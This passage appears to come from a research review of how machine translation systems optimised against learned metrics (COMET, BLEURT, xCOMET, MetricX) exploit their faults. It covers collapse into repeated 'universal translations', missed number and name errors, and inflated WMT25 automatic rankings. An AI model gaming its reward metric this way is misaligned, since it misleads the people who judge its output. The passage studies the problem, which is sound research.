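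The researchers then checked this automatically, and the table gives their results for English-to-German translation. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, measure how well numbers match the source and how well people's names match the reference. Valid changes, such as "3 pm" to "15:00", count as mismatches, so even human translations score below 100.

| Output | Numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|
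| Second human translation | 95.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.7 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 91.4 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 89.1 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 77.1 | 53.3 |

The researchers checked the number mismatches by hand for both directions and removed the false alarms. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version. The samples were the same each time, so the difference comes from the metric. The MQM version had the highest error rate even though it was trained on more careful ratings than the DA version.

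A second test measured how much COMET (DA) penalises each kind of error. Amrhein and Sennrich altered one word of a human translation and compared its MBR score before and after, using samples as references. On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a random noun by 0.232. When two human references replaced the samples and the alterations were made to beam search output, all the penalties were larger, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. The poor quality of the samples therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference. BLEU and chrF++ did not share COMET's low sensitivity to changes in numbers and names.

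To make COMET more sensitive to such errors, the researchers retrained it with about 61,000 artificial examples containing wrong numbers or names, roughly a tenth of the training data, and gave these examples lower ratings. In German output, the F1 score improved only from 89.1 to 90.2 for numbers and from 54.2 to 60.5 for names. Both stayed below the scores with chrF++. The researchers suspected that the underlying encoder gives different numbers very similar embeddings and that later training can hardly undo this.

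WMT's 2021 tests found that most neural metrics handle numbers well, but those tests compared a correct translation with a copy in which only the number differed. Choosing among samples is harder for a developer, because one candidate may have the right number and clumsy wording while another reads well and gets the number wrong. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a large collection of translation errors for testing metrics, therefore includes tests at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the correct candidate is worded very differently from the reference, such as "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". The wrong candidate matches the reference except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". This test is hard for lexical metrics too, since the wrong candidate has far more overlap with the reference.

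Names remain a problem for much newer metrics. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) scored the same translations against a correct reference and against a copy of it with names replaced. When only one name was replaced, xCOMET-XXL gave the translation a higher score with the faulty reference in 38% of segments, and MetricX-24-XXL did so in 30%. This evidence is indirect because the errors were in the reference, not the translation. But a metric sensitive to names would rarely give the mismatched pair the higher score.

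### Training a system until the metric fails

Selection can choose only among outputs that the model already produces. Training can change what it produces, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this to look for larger faults. They first trained translation models in the normal way, in six directions between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. Then they continued with minimum risk training, which minimises the expected loss:

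risk = Σ P(y | x) · Δ(y, reference), summing over the candidates y for source x

P is the probability the model assigns to a candidate, and Δ is a loss that is high when the metric's score is low. The model can reduce the risk by making high-scoring candidates more probable. It produced 12 candidates per sentence by beam search, and the candidates changed as the model learned. The researchers repeated the training with each of several metrics as the target.

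When BLEURT was the target for English-to-German translation, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned strongly negative. The model had largely stopped translating, and for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences it produced one of two almost identical German texts, whatever the source. Both are garbled hotel reviews that praise the hotel's location and call its staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that roughly means "help-helpful". One of these texts scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

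Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations. The hotel reviews probably came from the translation training data, which contain many similar ones, so the model could easily produce them, and BLEURT failed to penalise them. Training against BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns it, led the German-to-English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. In grammar correction, *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a deliberate attack of the same kind, which outputs one high-scoring sentence for every input.

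English to Chinese translation collapsed in the same way, but the three directions into English did not. In those, BLEURT rose by less than 2%, and COMET rose too. Adding a second metric to the target, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, prevented the collapse in German. The repeated sentences disappeared, and COMET improved. A text that exploits a fault in one metric may therefore score badly on another, as long as the two don't share that fault.

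Training with COMET as the target produced no universal translations, although Zouhar and colleagues later cited the experiment as if it had. From English to German, COMET rose by 13.4% and BLEURT by 1.7%, while BLEU fell by 14.8%. BLEU also fell in the other five directions, by 2.6% to 12.2%. Yan and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to express the same meaning in different words. This harmless interpretation may be correct, but nobody rated these translations. Yan and colleagues also warned that metrics that rise together may share an undiscovered fault.

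### Faults that later metrics have and have not repaired

Zouhar and colleagues tested COMET-22 and CometKiwi on outputs that any reader would reject. COMET-22 gave a real system's English-to-German translations an average score of 0.837. It gave random German sentences 0.373 and empty outputs 0.335, though a human rater would give them zero. CometKiwi penalized empty outputs less in German-to-English translation, scoring them 0.537 compared with 0.794 for real translations. It scored the empty output higher than the translation for 8 of 550 sentences.

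Output in the wrong language scored much higher. When the task required a Ukrainian translation, COMET-22 gave correct Ukrainian output 0.832 and Russian output 0.807. The paper recommends setting the score to zero for empty outputs and wrong languages, and running BLEU or chrF as an additional check. It also reports that an outdated version of the COMET software gave one system's German output 0.796 instead of 0.837. A difference that large could easily hide an improvement or be mistaken for one, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

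Metric developers have since dealt with some of these faults. Juraska and colleagues tested MetricX on pairs consisting of a good translation and a damaged one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the metric rated the good one better.

| Damage | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated but fluent text | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Part of the translation missing | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Whole translation repeated | 38.1 | 99.1 |
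| Final punctuation missing | 66.0 | 83.0 |

Artificial training examples account for much of the improvement in the first two rows, but they did not help with punctuation. The developers did not address wrong numbers and names.

Ranking a bad output below a good one is easier than giving it a suitably bad score. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics on another set of faulty outputs. MetricX-24 gave unrelated text a penalty of 24.2 out of 25, so that fault seems to be repaired. But empty outputs got a penalty of only 9.6. Fluent translations into the wrong language got 3.1, less than the 5 points for one major error under MQM. On a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better, xCOMET gave 74 to empty outputs, 82 to copies of the source and 86 to translations into the wrong language.

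Remedy-R, the metric introduced in the same paper, is a language model that writes an analysis of the translation before scoring it. When given a reference translation, its largest version gave 0 to empty outputs, 3 to copies of the source and 8 to outputs in the wrong language. The smallest version still gave copies of the source 77, so written reasoning alone does not prevent high scores for failed translations.

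Lexical metrics have many faults, and chrF is weaker overall than the learned metrics, but it is a useful check on them because it catches some faults they miss. *ACES* (2023) rates metrics on a scale from −1, for one that always scores the wrong translation higher, to 1, for one that never does. On mistranslations, chrF scored 0.16, COMET-22 0.40 and CometKiwi 0.61. On output in the wrong language, the order was reversed, with chrF at 0.69, COMET-22 at 0.08 and CometKiwi at −0.31. The wrong-language test is harsh on CometKiwi, because its input does not specify which language is required.

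### Whether ordinary optimisation reaches these faults

Much of this evidence concerns outputs that a normal system would never produce. The German model that wrote hotel reviews reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 steps of minimum risk training, compared with 550 steps for the model trained on COMET. A developer who looked at a few outputs would have noticed the problem. Empty and random outputs also score well below real translations on average, so a reranker that has at least one decent candidate will almost never choose them.

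This objection holds for universal translations, but not for the wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich found those errors using standard MBR decoding with 100 samples, a tenth of what Freitag and colleagues used, and the errors were in fluent sentences that a reader without the source would accept. They trained nothing against COMET and built no artificial outputs for their main comparison. The statistical argument doesn't require extreme outputs either, since it already applies to the best of 20.

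The scores also give no clear warning before a collapse. Yan and colleagues observed that early in the BLEURT training, BLEURT and COMET were both rising while BLEU was falling. The run with COMET as the target showed the same pattern and never collapsed, so a developer could not have told from these scores alone which run would end up producing hotel reviews.

The number errors do not show that MBR decoding makes translations worse overall. Amrhein and Sennrich did not collect human ratings of whole translations, and the professional annotators in the BLEURT experiment preferred the MBR output despite any such errors. A system can improve overall even if its metric fails to penalize one serious kind of mistake.

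The size of the effect today is harder to judge. In 2022, beam search got more numbers right than any form of MBR decoding, so many of the errors came from the raw samples of small models. Current models presumably make fewer such mistakes, so there are fewer for a metric to fail to penalize. But their samples also differ less in quality, and by the formula above, metric error then accounts for a larger share of any gain from selection. Reinforcement learning adds a risk because a model can learn to produce outputs it would rarely have sampled before. Such training has already exposed failures in quality estimators.

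## The case that the training objective and its data decide

The harmless and gaming interpretations both attribute falling overlap to optimising for a learned metric. But a developer who picks a target metric also picks a training objective and example outputs, and these choices may determine whether overlap falls. Xu and colleagues had early evidence of this, although they blamed their drop in BLEU on BLEU itself. On the same preference data, CPO lowered BLEU by an average of 4.8 points for translation from English into five languages, while SFT and DPO each lowered it by only 1.0. However, SFT and DPO barely changed the learned scores, so the comparison did not show whether a method could raise those scores without losing overlap.

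In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) examined this by varying the objective and the data separately. They used ALMA, the model from the CPO experiments, with the CPO team's training settings.

### SFT and CPO on the same data

Like the CPO team, the researchers built their preference pairs from ALMA's translation, GPT-4's translation and the human reference, but they scored these candidates with xCOMET-QE alone, which is xCOMET without a reference. They then trained one copy of ALMA with SFT on the chosen outputs and another with CPO on the pairs. The table gives the scores on the WMT 2022 test set, all with greedy decoding.

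| Direction and training | xCOMET-QE (target) | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English: before training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Out of English: SFT | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| Out of English: CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Into English: before training | 87.80 | 80.86 | 58.53 |
| Into English: SFT | 89.13 | 81.49 | 59.82 |
| Into English: CPO | 89.95 | 81.89 | 59.83 |

In translation out of English, SFT raised all three scores. CPO raised the learned scores further but lowered chrF by 1.8 points, with a drop in each of the five languages. In translation into English, chrF rose by 1.3 points under both objectives, with a gain in every language. CPO therefore made the metrics diverge only in translation out of English, although the target metric and selection rule were the same in both directions.

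When the researchers used CometKiwi as the target instead, CPO again lowered chrF for translation out of English, to 48.11. It raised CometKiwi by 2.5 points but xCOMET-QE by only 0.3, less than the 0.5 from SFT. Part of CPO's advantage was therefore specific to the metric used to pick the examples.

SFT raised both kinds of score, but this result is weaker than it looks. In translation out of English, SFT gained only 0.5 points on CometKiwi, against 2.4 for CPO, and lexical overlap might start to fall once any method raises the learned score far enough. Xu and colleagues' version of SFT, trained on nearly the same data, also lowered BLEU slightly. Looking at how CPO changes a model's probabilities helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the amount of optimisation.

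### What the rejected output adds to SFT

The CPO loss combines a preference term with the SFT term. For one pair, with c as the chosen output and r as the rejected one, differentiating that loss with respect to the model's parameters gives:

gradient = −(1 + βw) · ∇log p(c) + βw · ∇log p(r)

where w = σ(β · log p(r) − β · log p(c))

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The SFT gradient is −∇log p(c), so CPO slightly strengthens the pull towards the chosen output and adds a push away from the rejected one. Both additions have weight βw. Since w lies between 0 and 1 and β was 0.1 in these experiments, the push has at most a tenth of the weight of the SFT pull.

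The value of w depends on which of the two outputs already has the higher probability under the model. Suppose a machine translation has a log-probability of −20 and a freer human translation of the same sentence has −60. These numbers are invented, but a model usually gives its own phrasing a much higher probability than a person's.

| Pair | w | Pull towards chosen | Push away from rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
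| Machine text chosen, human text rejected | 0.018 | 1.002 | 0.002 |
| Human text chosen, machine text rejected | 0.982 | 1.098 | 0.098 |

In the first pair, the model already gives the chosen text a higher probability than the rejected text, and CPO is almost identical to SFT. In the second, the push is 55 times as strong, and it moves the model away from the kind of text it normally writes. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, so w starts at 0.5 for every pair. CPO has no such copy, so it pushes hardest where the chosen text is improbable.

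The push of 0.098 is much smaller than the pull of 1.098 in the formula, but their relative strength in practice depends on how the software computes the loss. The formula sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an output. If a program averages the SFT term over the tokens but sums the others, the SFT weight for a 40-token translation shrinks from 1 to 0.025, and the push away from the rejected text becomes about four times as strong as the SFT term.

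If the two outputs begin with the same words, the formula's extra pull and push cancel on those words, so CPO matches plain SFT until the outputs first differ. The loss also doesn't specify where the probability taken from the rejected text should go. Some of it may go to a third wording that appears in neither output and that no metric has scored.

### Changing the candidates

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues next removed one source of candidates at a time, and then forced the chosen output to always come from the same source. In the forced versions, the rejected output was still a candidate with a lower xCOMET-QE score, and they dropped sentences with no such candidate. They also built pairs with chrF as the target. The table gives the results for translation out of English. Before training, the model scored 81.17 on CometKiwi and 49.49 on chrF.

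| Training pairs | CometKiwi, SFT | chrF, SFT | CometKiwi, CPO | chrF, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 81.67 | 50.28 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Without ALMA's translations | 81.65 | 50.52 | 83.13 | 48.54 |
| Without GPT-4's translations | 81.74 | 50.06 | 83.16 | 46.82 |
| Without human references | 81.33 | 50.05 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| ALMA's translation always chosen | 81.21 | 49.35 | 81.06 | 48.56 |
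| GPT-4's translation always chosen | 80.83 | 50.73 | 78.81 | 50.22 |
| Human reference always chosen | 81.94 | 50.12 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| chrF as target, all three sources | 81.70 | 50.30 | 80.99 | 42.50 |
| chrF as target, without references | 80.96 | 50.57 | 79.37 | 51.11 |

The data made little difference to SFT, whose chrF stayed between 49.4 and 50.7. CPO was far more sensitive to the source of its examples, with chrF ranging from 39.8 to 51.1. The human references mattered most. Without them, chrF rose above its starting value, but CometKiwi improved by only 0.8 points instead of 2.4, so the references also accounted for most of CPO's gain on that metric.

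The runs with chrF as the target show that CPO is only loosely tied to the metric it is meant to optimise. A reference always has a perfect chrF score, so it is the chosen output whenever it is among the candidates. Training on these pairs lowered chrF by 7.0 points out of English and by 13.2 into English. With the references removed, the same procedure raised chrF by 1.6 points out of English but lowered both learned scores. CPO uses the metric only to rank the training examples, not to score the text the model goes on to write, so the model's outputs can get worse on the target metric even when every training pair is ordered correctly.

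### Rejecting references or choosing them

An obvious explanation for the fall in overlap is that CPO trains the model to avoid human wording, and the training data seem to support it. The rejected outputs had an average chrF of 78.5 against the references, and the chosen ones averaged 76.0. These averages are high because the references are among the candidates and score 100 against themselves, while the machine translations scored about 60. So the reference must have been the rejected output in nearly half of the pairs and the chosen one in about 40%.

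The forced versions count against this explanation. When GPT-4's translation was always chosen, a reference could appear only as the rejected output, yet chrF rose slightly. When ALMA's translation was always chosen, chrF fell by 0.9 points. It collapsed to 39.81 when the reference was always chosen and a machine translation was always rejected. SFT on references chosen in the same way raised chrF to 50.12, so imitating human wording did no harm by itself, and the damage came from combining it with training the model away from machine wording.

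The gradient explains this well. When the reference is the rejected output, its probability is usually low already, so w is small and the preference term has almost no effect. When the reference is the chosen output, w is large, and the model moves away from its own fluent phrasing faster than it can learn a translator's. If ALMA's own translation is always chosen, CPO should therefore behave much like SFT, and the two finished within 0.8 points of each other on chrF and 0.2 on CometKiwi.

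This also helps explain the difference between directions. When Xu and colleagues scored nearly the same data, the references scored slightly higher than ALMA's translations out of English and much lower than its translations into English. The reference was therefore probably the chosen output more often out of English, which is where overlap fell. English itself does not seem to be the reason for the difference, because chrF into English also dropped, from 58.5 to 48.8, when the reference was always chosen.

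This account is based on the formula and final scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't track the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts during training, which would have tested the account directly. The account also doesn't explain why a mixture of pairs that includes references gave the highest CometKiwi score, even though always choosing the reference lowered the score.

A second explanation, a mismatch between sources, fits some of the results. ALMA, GPT-4 and human translators each have wording habits that are unrelated to quality. If the chosen output always comes from one source, the model can reduce the loss by learning to recognise that source's habits. This would explain why the trained model's xCOMET-QE score fell from 91.91 to 90.50 in the GPT-4 run, even though every chosen output scored higher on that metric than its rejected partner.

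The averages also hide cases in which lexical metrics fell sharply while learned metrics held steady or improved. With the reference always chosen, the model's chrF from English to Russian dropped from 51.9 to 42.2 and its BLEU from 25.9 to 15.8. Over the same training, xCOMET-QE rose from 92.8 to 93.4, CometKiwi stayed level, and the MetricX penalty improved from 2.04 to 1.73. German showed a similar pattern on xCOMET-QE and MetricX. These translations may be free but sound, or they may be bad in a way that three learned metrics fail to detect. The study had no human evaluation, so it is unclear which, and the same is true of its smaller divergences.

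### Pairs from the model's own samples

If mixing sources causes the problem, pairs from a single source should avoid it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA and ranked them by xCOMET-QE. They chose one that scored above ALMA's greedy translation as the chosen output and one that scored below it as the rejected output. At first they matched the average scores of the original pairs, about 97 for chosen outputs and 88 for rejected ones, so that mainly the source of the text changed.

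They then tried nine combinations of quality levels for the chosen and rejected outputs. In the best combination, the chosen outputs scored about 5% higher than the greedy translation and the rejected outputs about 10% lower. Results were worse when the rejected outputs were very good or very bad, or when the chosen outputs were only slightly better than the greedy translation. The table compares the models on translation out of English, using two years of test data.

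| CPO training pairs | CometKiwi, 2022 | chrF, 2022 | CometKiwi, 2023 | chrF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.17 | 49.49 | 73.08 | 47.31 |
| Three sources | 83.60 | 47.69 | 76.75 | 44.29 |
| Three sources, without references | 81.97 | 50.67 | 74.46 | 48.88 |
| Own samples, matched quality | 82.91 | 49.02 | 76.01 | 46.65 |
| Own samples, tuned quality | 83.47 | 49.11 | 76.87 | 46.48 |

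On the 2022 data, the tuned pairs kept 95% of the gain in CometKiwi with about a fifth of the loss in chrF. The researchers had picked the best combination by its score on that same test set, which favours it in the 2022 results. But it did equally well on the 2023 data, where it slightly beat the three-source pairs on CometKiwi and lost 0.8 points of chrF instead of 3.0.

This is the best evidence in the study for the third interpretation. The learned score rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, so the amount of optimisation can't explain why one model lost so much more overlap. Most of the loss came from the choice of examples and was avoidable. But a small loss remained, and the learned scores may still exaggerate the improvement.

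The choice of rejected text also affects the learned scores. Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones, damaged by deleting and swapping words at random. For translation out of English, the score from KIWI-XXL, the same large version of CometKiwi, then rose from 82.66 before training to only 83.13, compared with 85.74 when the rejected translations were natural. The model presumably learned little from the damaged copies because it rarely garbled its word order to begin with.

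### Whether training suppresses the chosen output too

Preference training can lower the probability of the responses it is supposed to favour, even while the training loss keeps improving. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. A loss of lexical overlap can likewise be harmless or harmful. In the experiments of *DPO-Shift* (2025), the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply after DPO, on both training and test data.

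DPO permits this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. If both become less probable but the rejected one falls faster, the loss improves. CPO's SFT term works against such a fall, and the gradient shows how strongly. Let g(c) and g(r) be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small training step on a single pair, the change in log p(c) is proportional to:

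(1 + βw) · |g(c)|² − βw · g(c)·g(r)

Without the SFT term, the 1 disappears, and the chosen output loses probability whenever g(c)·g(r) is larger than |g(c)|². This can easily happen when the two texts are similar. With the SFT term and a β of 0.1, g(c)·g(r) would have to be at least 11 times |g(c)|² for the chosen output to lose probability. If the software averages the SFT term over 40 tokens, that factor drops to 1.25, which leaves very little protection. Displacement is therefore a possible but untested cause of the lost overlap under CPO.

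Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, a later paper by the first author of the CPO study, describe a related problem that they call over-rejection. Chosen and rejected translations often differ by only a few words, so training the model to avoid the whole rejected text also discourages most of the words in the chosen one. This pushes the model's writing style away from the chosen examples. Their remedy, Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), multiplies the rejected output's term in the loss by a factor τ:

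τ = min(e^(η·z) − 1, 1)

Here z is the difference between the two outputs' average log-probabilities per token, and η is a hyperparameter. If the model assigns both outputs the same average, τ is 0 and the rejected output has no effect. The rejected output's term reaches full strength once η·z is about 0.69. The resulting model covers 50 languages and scored higher on COMET-22 than earlier open multilingual models in every translation direction tested.

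Over-rejection doesn't fit the ALMA ablations very well. Two samples from the same model should resemble each other more than a machine translation resembles a human one, so training on pairs of the model's own samples should have reduced overlap the most, but it reduced overlap much less than training on mixed pairs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not report how similar the paired texts were, however, and over-rejection may account for the small loss from training on the model's own samples.

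### Reinforcement learning with the same kind of target

Two studies from the same Lisbon group used reinforcement learning to optimise learned metrics. Unlike CPO, reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes during training. Both studies used PPO, which predates GRPO and limits how much each update can change the model.

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) trained T5, an older general-purpose text model, to translate from English to German and French, using COMET-QE, an early quality estimator, as the reward. For German, they compared training on the full WMT 2016 corpus of 4.5 million sentence pairs with training on the 500,000 pairs that COMET-QE rated highest.

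With the same German model, reward and algorithm, reinforcement learning on the full corpus raised COMET-QE from 39.5 to 42.4 but lowered chrF from 61.3 to 60.5. On the filtered pairs, it raised COMET-QE by a similar amount, to 41.7, and also raised chrF, to 61.7. When the initial training also used the filtered pairs, which by itself raised both learned and lexical scores, reinforcement learning added another 2.7 points of COMET-QE and 0.3 of chrF.

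These differences in chrF are small, and the pattern does not hold for French, where reinforcement learning on the full corpus raised chrF from 57.2 to 60.0. The French model started with much lower scores on the learned metrics, so correcting plain errors may have raised its overlap, as it probably did in the DQO experiments. Unfiltered data can therefore turn a gain in overlap into a loss, but it doesn't always.

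The same German experiment also included reranking. With the filtered model, picking the best of 100 samples by COMET-QE raised COMET-QE from 42.0 to 53.8 but lowered chrF from 62.0 to 58.7. Reinforcement learning had raised both scores, but its COMET-QE gain was only a quarter as large. The different effects on chrF may be due as much to how hard each method optimised as to the method itself.

### Reinforcement learning against CPO

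In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) directly compared two forms of reinforcement learning and CPO, using xCOMET in all three. In the sentence-level form of reinforcement learning, the model received one score per translation. In the token-level form, it received a reward for each word, based on the errors xCOMET marked: 8 for a correct word, 4 for one in a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical one. For CPO, they sampled 16 translations per sentence and used xCOMET to form the preference pairs.

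The table gives the English-to-German results on the WMT 2018 test set for NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. Two professional translators also rated 200 of the translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.69 | 72.46 | 66.34 | – | – |
| SFT on references | 94.97 | 72.57 | 67.38 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
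| CPO | 95.31 | 73.08 | 66.10 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Sentence-level reinforcement learning | 95.55 | 72.84 | 67.34 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level reinforcement learning | 96.18 | 75.16 | 67.47 | 66.9 | 56.1 |

Both forms of reinforcement learning raised xCOMET more than CPO did and kept chrF at the level of SFT, while CPO's chrF ended 1.2 to 1.4 points lower. Part of this gap may exist because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. If CPO started from the untrained model, it lowered chrF by only 0.2 points and missed the improvement from SFT.

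The human ratings make this case more informative than the ALMA experiments. CPO beat SFT on xCOMET and CometKiwi but lost to it on chrF, and both raters preferred SFT. Of the three metrics, only chrF, the lexical one, ranked the two systems correctly. However, the second rater preferred SFT by only one point, and the sample of 200 sentences is small. Xu and colleagues' raters had preferred a CPO model, but that was for Chinese-to-English translation, with a different model and different pairs.

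The ratings also suggest that a gain on a learned metric may not be real even when lexical overlap stays stable. Token-level training scored 2.3 points higher on CometKiwi than sentence-level training, with almost the same chrF, but the raters found no consistent difference between the two. On longer texts from WMT 2024, with Tower, a stronger translation model, human raters did prefer the token-level version, by 2.3 points on the same scale.

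Tower's automatic scores on that test set differed more clearly between the methods. Token-level training raised xCOMET from 88.5 to 91.9 and chrF from 62.6 to 65.6. CPO lowered xCOMET to 87.8, even though that was the metric it targeted, and chrF to 61.1. Lexical overlap therefore rose under one objective that optimised for xCOMET and fell under another.

The NLLB results between English and French do not fit this pattern. Token-level training lowered chrF by about 7 points in each direction, while BLEU and most of the learned scores rose. Ramos and colleagues suggested that the training favours token-level features over character-level accuracy, but that is hard to reconcile with the German results, where the same method left chrF unchanged. BLEU and chrF rarely diverge this much, and a difference in how the text was formatted or scored could also explain the gap. Until the discrepancy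 is explained, the French figures are poor evidence about overlap.

### Later work on preference training

Researchers have continued to adjust both the training objective and the data. *CRPO* (2025) uses the same source sentences as CPO and judges translations by the average of their xCOMET and CometKiwi scores. It tests the method on the same ten translation directions, but with COMET and BLEURT, which do not show whether lexical overlap fell.

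Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied a case much like the one where CPO did badly, in which the chosen texts are worse overall than the model's own output. Amazon had human corrections of translations by older systems. A newer model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, produced translations that were better than the corrected texts in most respects, but the corrections still contained useful lessons about style, such as preferring conversational Hindi to formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit.

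The researchers paired each corrected text, as the chosen output, with the old system's raw text, as the rejected one. They then trained the same model on the same pairs with several objectives. An LLM checked each English-to-Hindi translation on seven criteria, including accuracy, fluency and style. The share of segments that passed all seven rose by 1.8 percentage points with SFT and fell by 0.4 with DPO, a change too small to distinguish from noise. It rose by 14.9 points with StalePO, the researchers' own objective. Professional translators, who checked 2,000 segments on the same criteria, found a rise of 13.8 points.

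StalePO tends to lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected text, and lowers the rejected one more. A second term penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less probable, and a third limits how far the probabilities of individual tokens can drift. A version without the token-level term gained 7.4 points, but no single component produced a clear gain on its own. Lowering the probability of a chosen output is therefore not harmful in itself, if another part of the objective protects what the model already does well. CPO lacks this protection because its SFT term moves the model towards the chosen text whether or not that text is better than the model's own. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that CPO would therefore do harm with their data, but they tested plain SFT instead of CPO.

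They also left out BLEU and other reference-based scores, because these fall when a correct conversational word differs from the old correction. Their results therefore show that the objective can decide whether quality improves, but not how overlap with the references changed. Style and fluency improved, but the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the LLM and by 3.5 according to the translators.

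## Do human judges confirm the gains?

Human ratings are the best way to decide between the harmless and gaming interpretations, because both predict the same automatic scores. If the divergence is harmless, raters should prefer the optimised text by about as much as the learned metric predicts. If gaming explains part of the rise in the learned score, raters should see a smaller improvement, none, or a decline.

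Showing that optimisation made translations worse takes different evidence from showing that it improved them less than the metric indicated. Suppose optimisation raises a system's human rating from 70 to 80, and the metric then scores it above a rival that people rate at 85. In a competition, the system drops from first place to second when the human ratings arrive, even though optimisation helped. A competition can therefore show that a metric overrates a system, but showing that optimisation made the translations worse requires human ratings of the same system with and without it.

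Such paired ratings exist for some older models, with mixed results. Annotators preferred MBR output chosen with BLEURT to beam search output from the same model, and they preferred ALMA-R to ALMA. But they rated output reranked with early quality estimators well below beam search output. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes et al., 2022) likewise found that reranking with COMET-QE raised COMET scores in every setting but produced markedly worse translations.

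### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of newer systems. WMT's 2025 competition covered 60 systems, 36 of them from participating teams. The organisers could not afford human ratings for all of them, so they first ranked the systems automatically and sent about 18 per translation direction to human annotators.

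The automatic ranking, AutoRank, normally combines five scores. Two come from learned metrics that use the reference, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, and one from a quality estimator, CometKiwi-XL. The other two come from LLMs, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which receive a prompt called GEMBA-ESA that asks them to rate translations as an ESA annotator would. For each metric, the organisers rescale a system's average score x:

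z = (x − median) / (highest − 25th percentile)

The median, highest score and 25th percentile are calculated across all systems in that direction. Dividing by this range keeps a few very bad systems from shrinking the differences between the good ones. The organisers then average z over the five metrics and rescale the result so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers acknowledged that some teams had optimised for the metrics used in the ranking. They hoped that mixing several kinds of metric would limit the resulting bias, but noted that learned metrics correlate highly with one another and that some teams had used one of the ranking metrics, GEMBA-ESA, as a training reward.

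Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, had the best AutoRank in every direction except English to Bhojpuri. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) accordingly announced first place in 30 of 31 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues report that the model's reinforcement learning rewarded both its score on xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one metric in AutoRank, and a GEMBA score from the language model DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five scores were therefore closely related to scores used in the model's training reward.

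People then rated translations in 16 directions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The table shows four directions in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and a range of ranks means the ratings could not separate a system from its neighbours.

| Direction | Gemini's AutoRank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Gemini's human score | Human translation's score |
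|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 3.4 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.8 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English–Japanese | 2.5 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 5.8 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

Gemini finished in the top group in 14 of the 16 directions and Shy-hunyuan-MT in three: Czech to Ukrainian, English to Italian and English to Korean. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training signal may explain the discrepancy. They observed similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

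They describe Shy-hunyuan-MT as considerably below the top systems, a description that fits some directions better than others. Annotators used ESA in 11 directions, not counting Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, and in eight of these Shy-hunyuan-MT scored within four points of the best machine translation. It scored above GPT-4.1 in six directions. It was also the best constrained system (open weights and at most 20 billion parameters), winning that category in ten directions.

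The metrics therefore exaggerated the quality of a good system. The results don't show that reinforcement learning harmed it, because nobody rated the same model without that training. They also don't show whether its overlap with the references fell, because AutoRank includes no lexical metric in most translation directions, so they are evidence about gaming but not about what a falling chrF score means.

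### Egyptian Arabic

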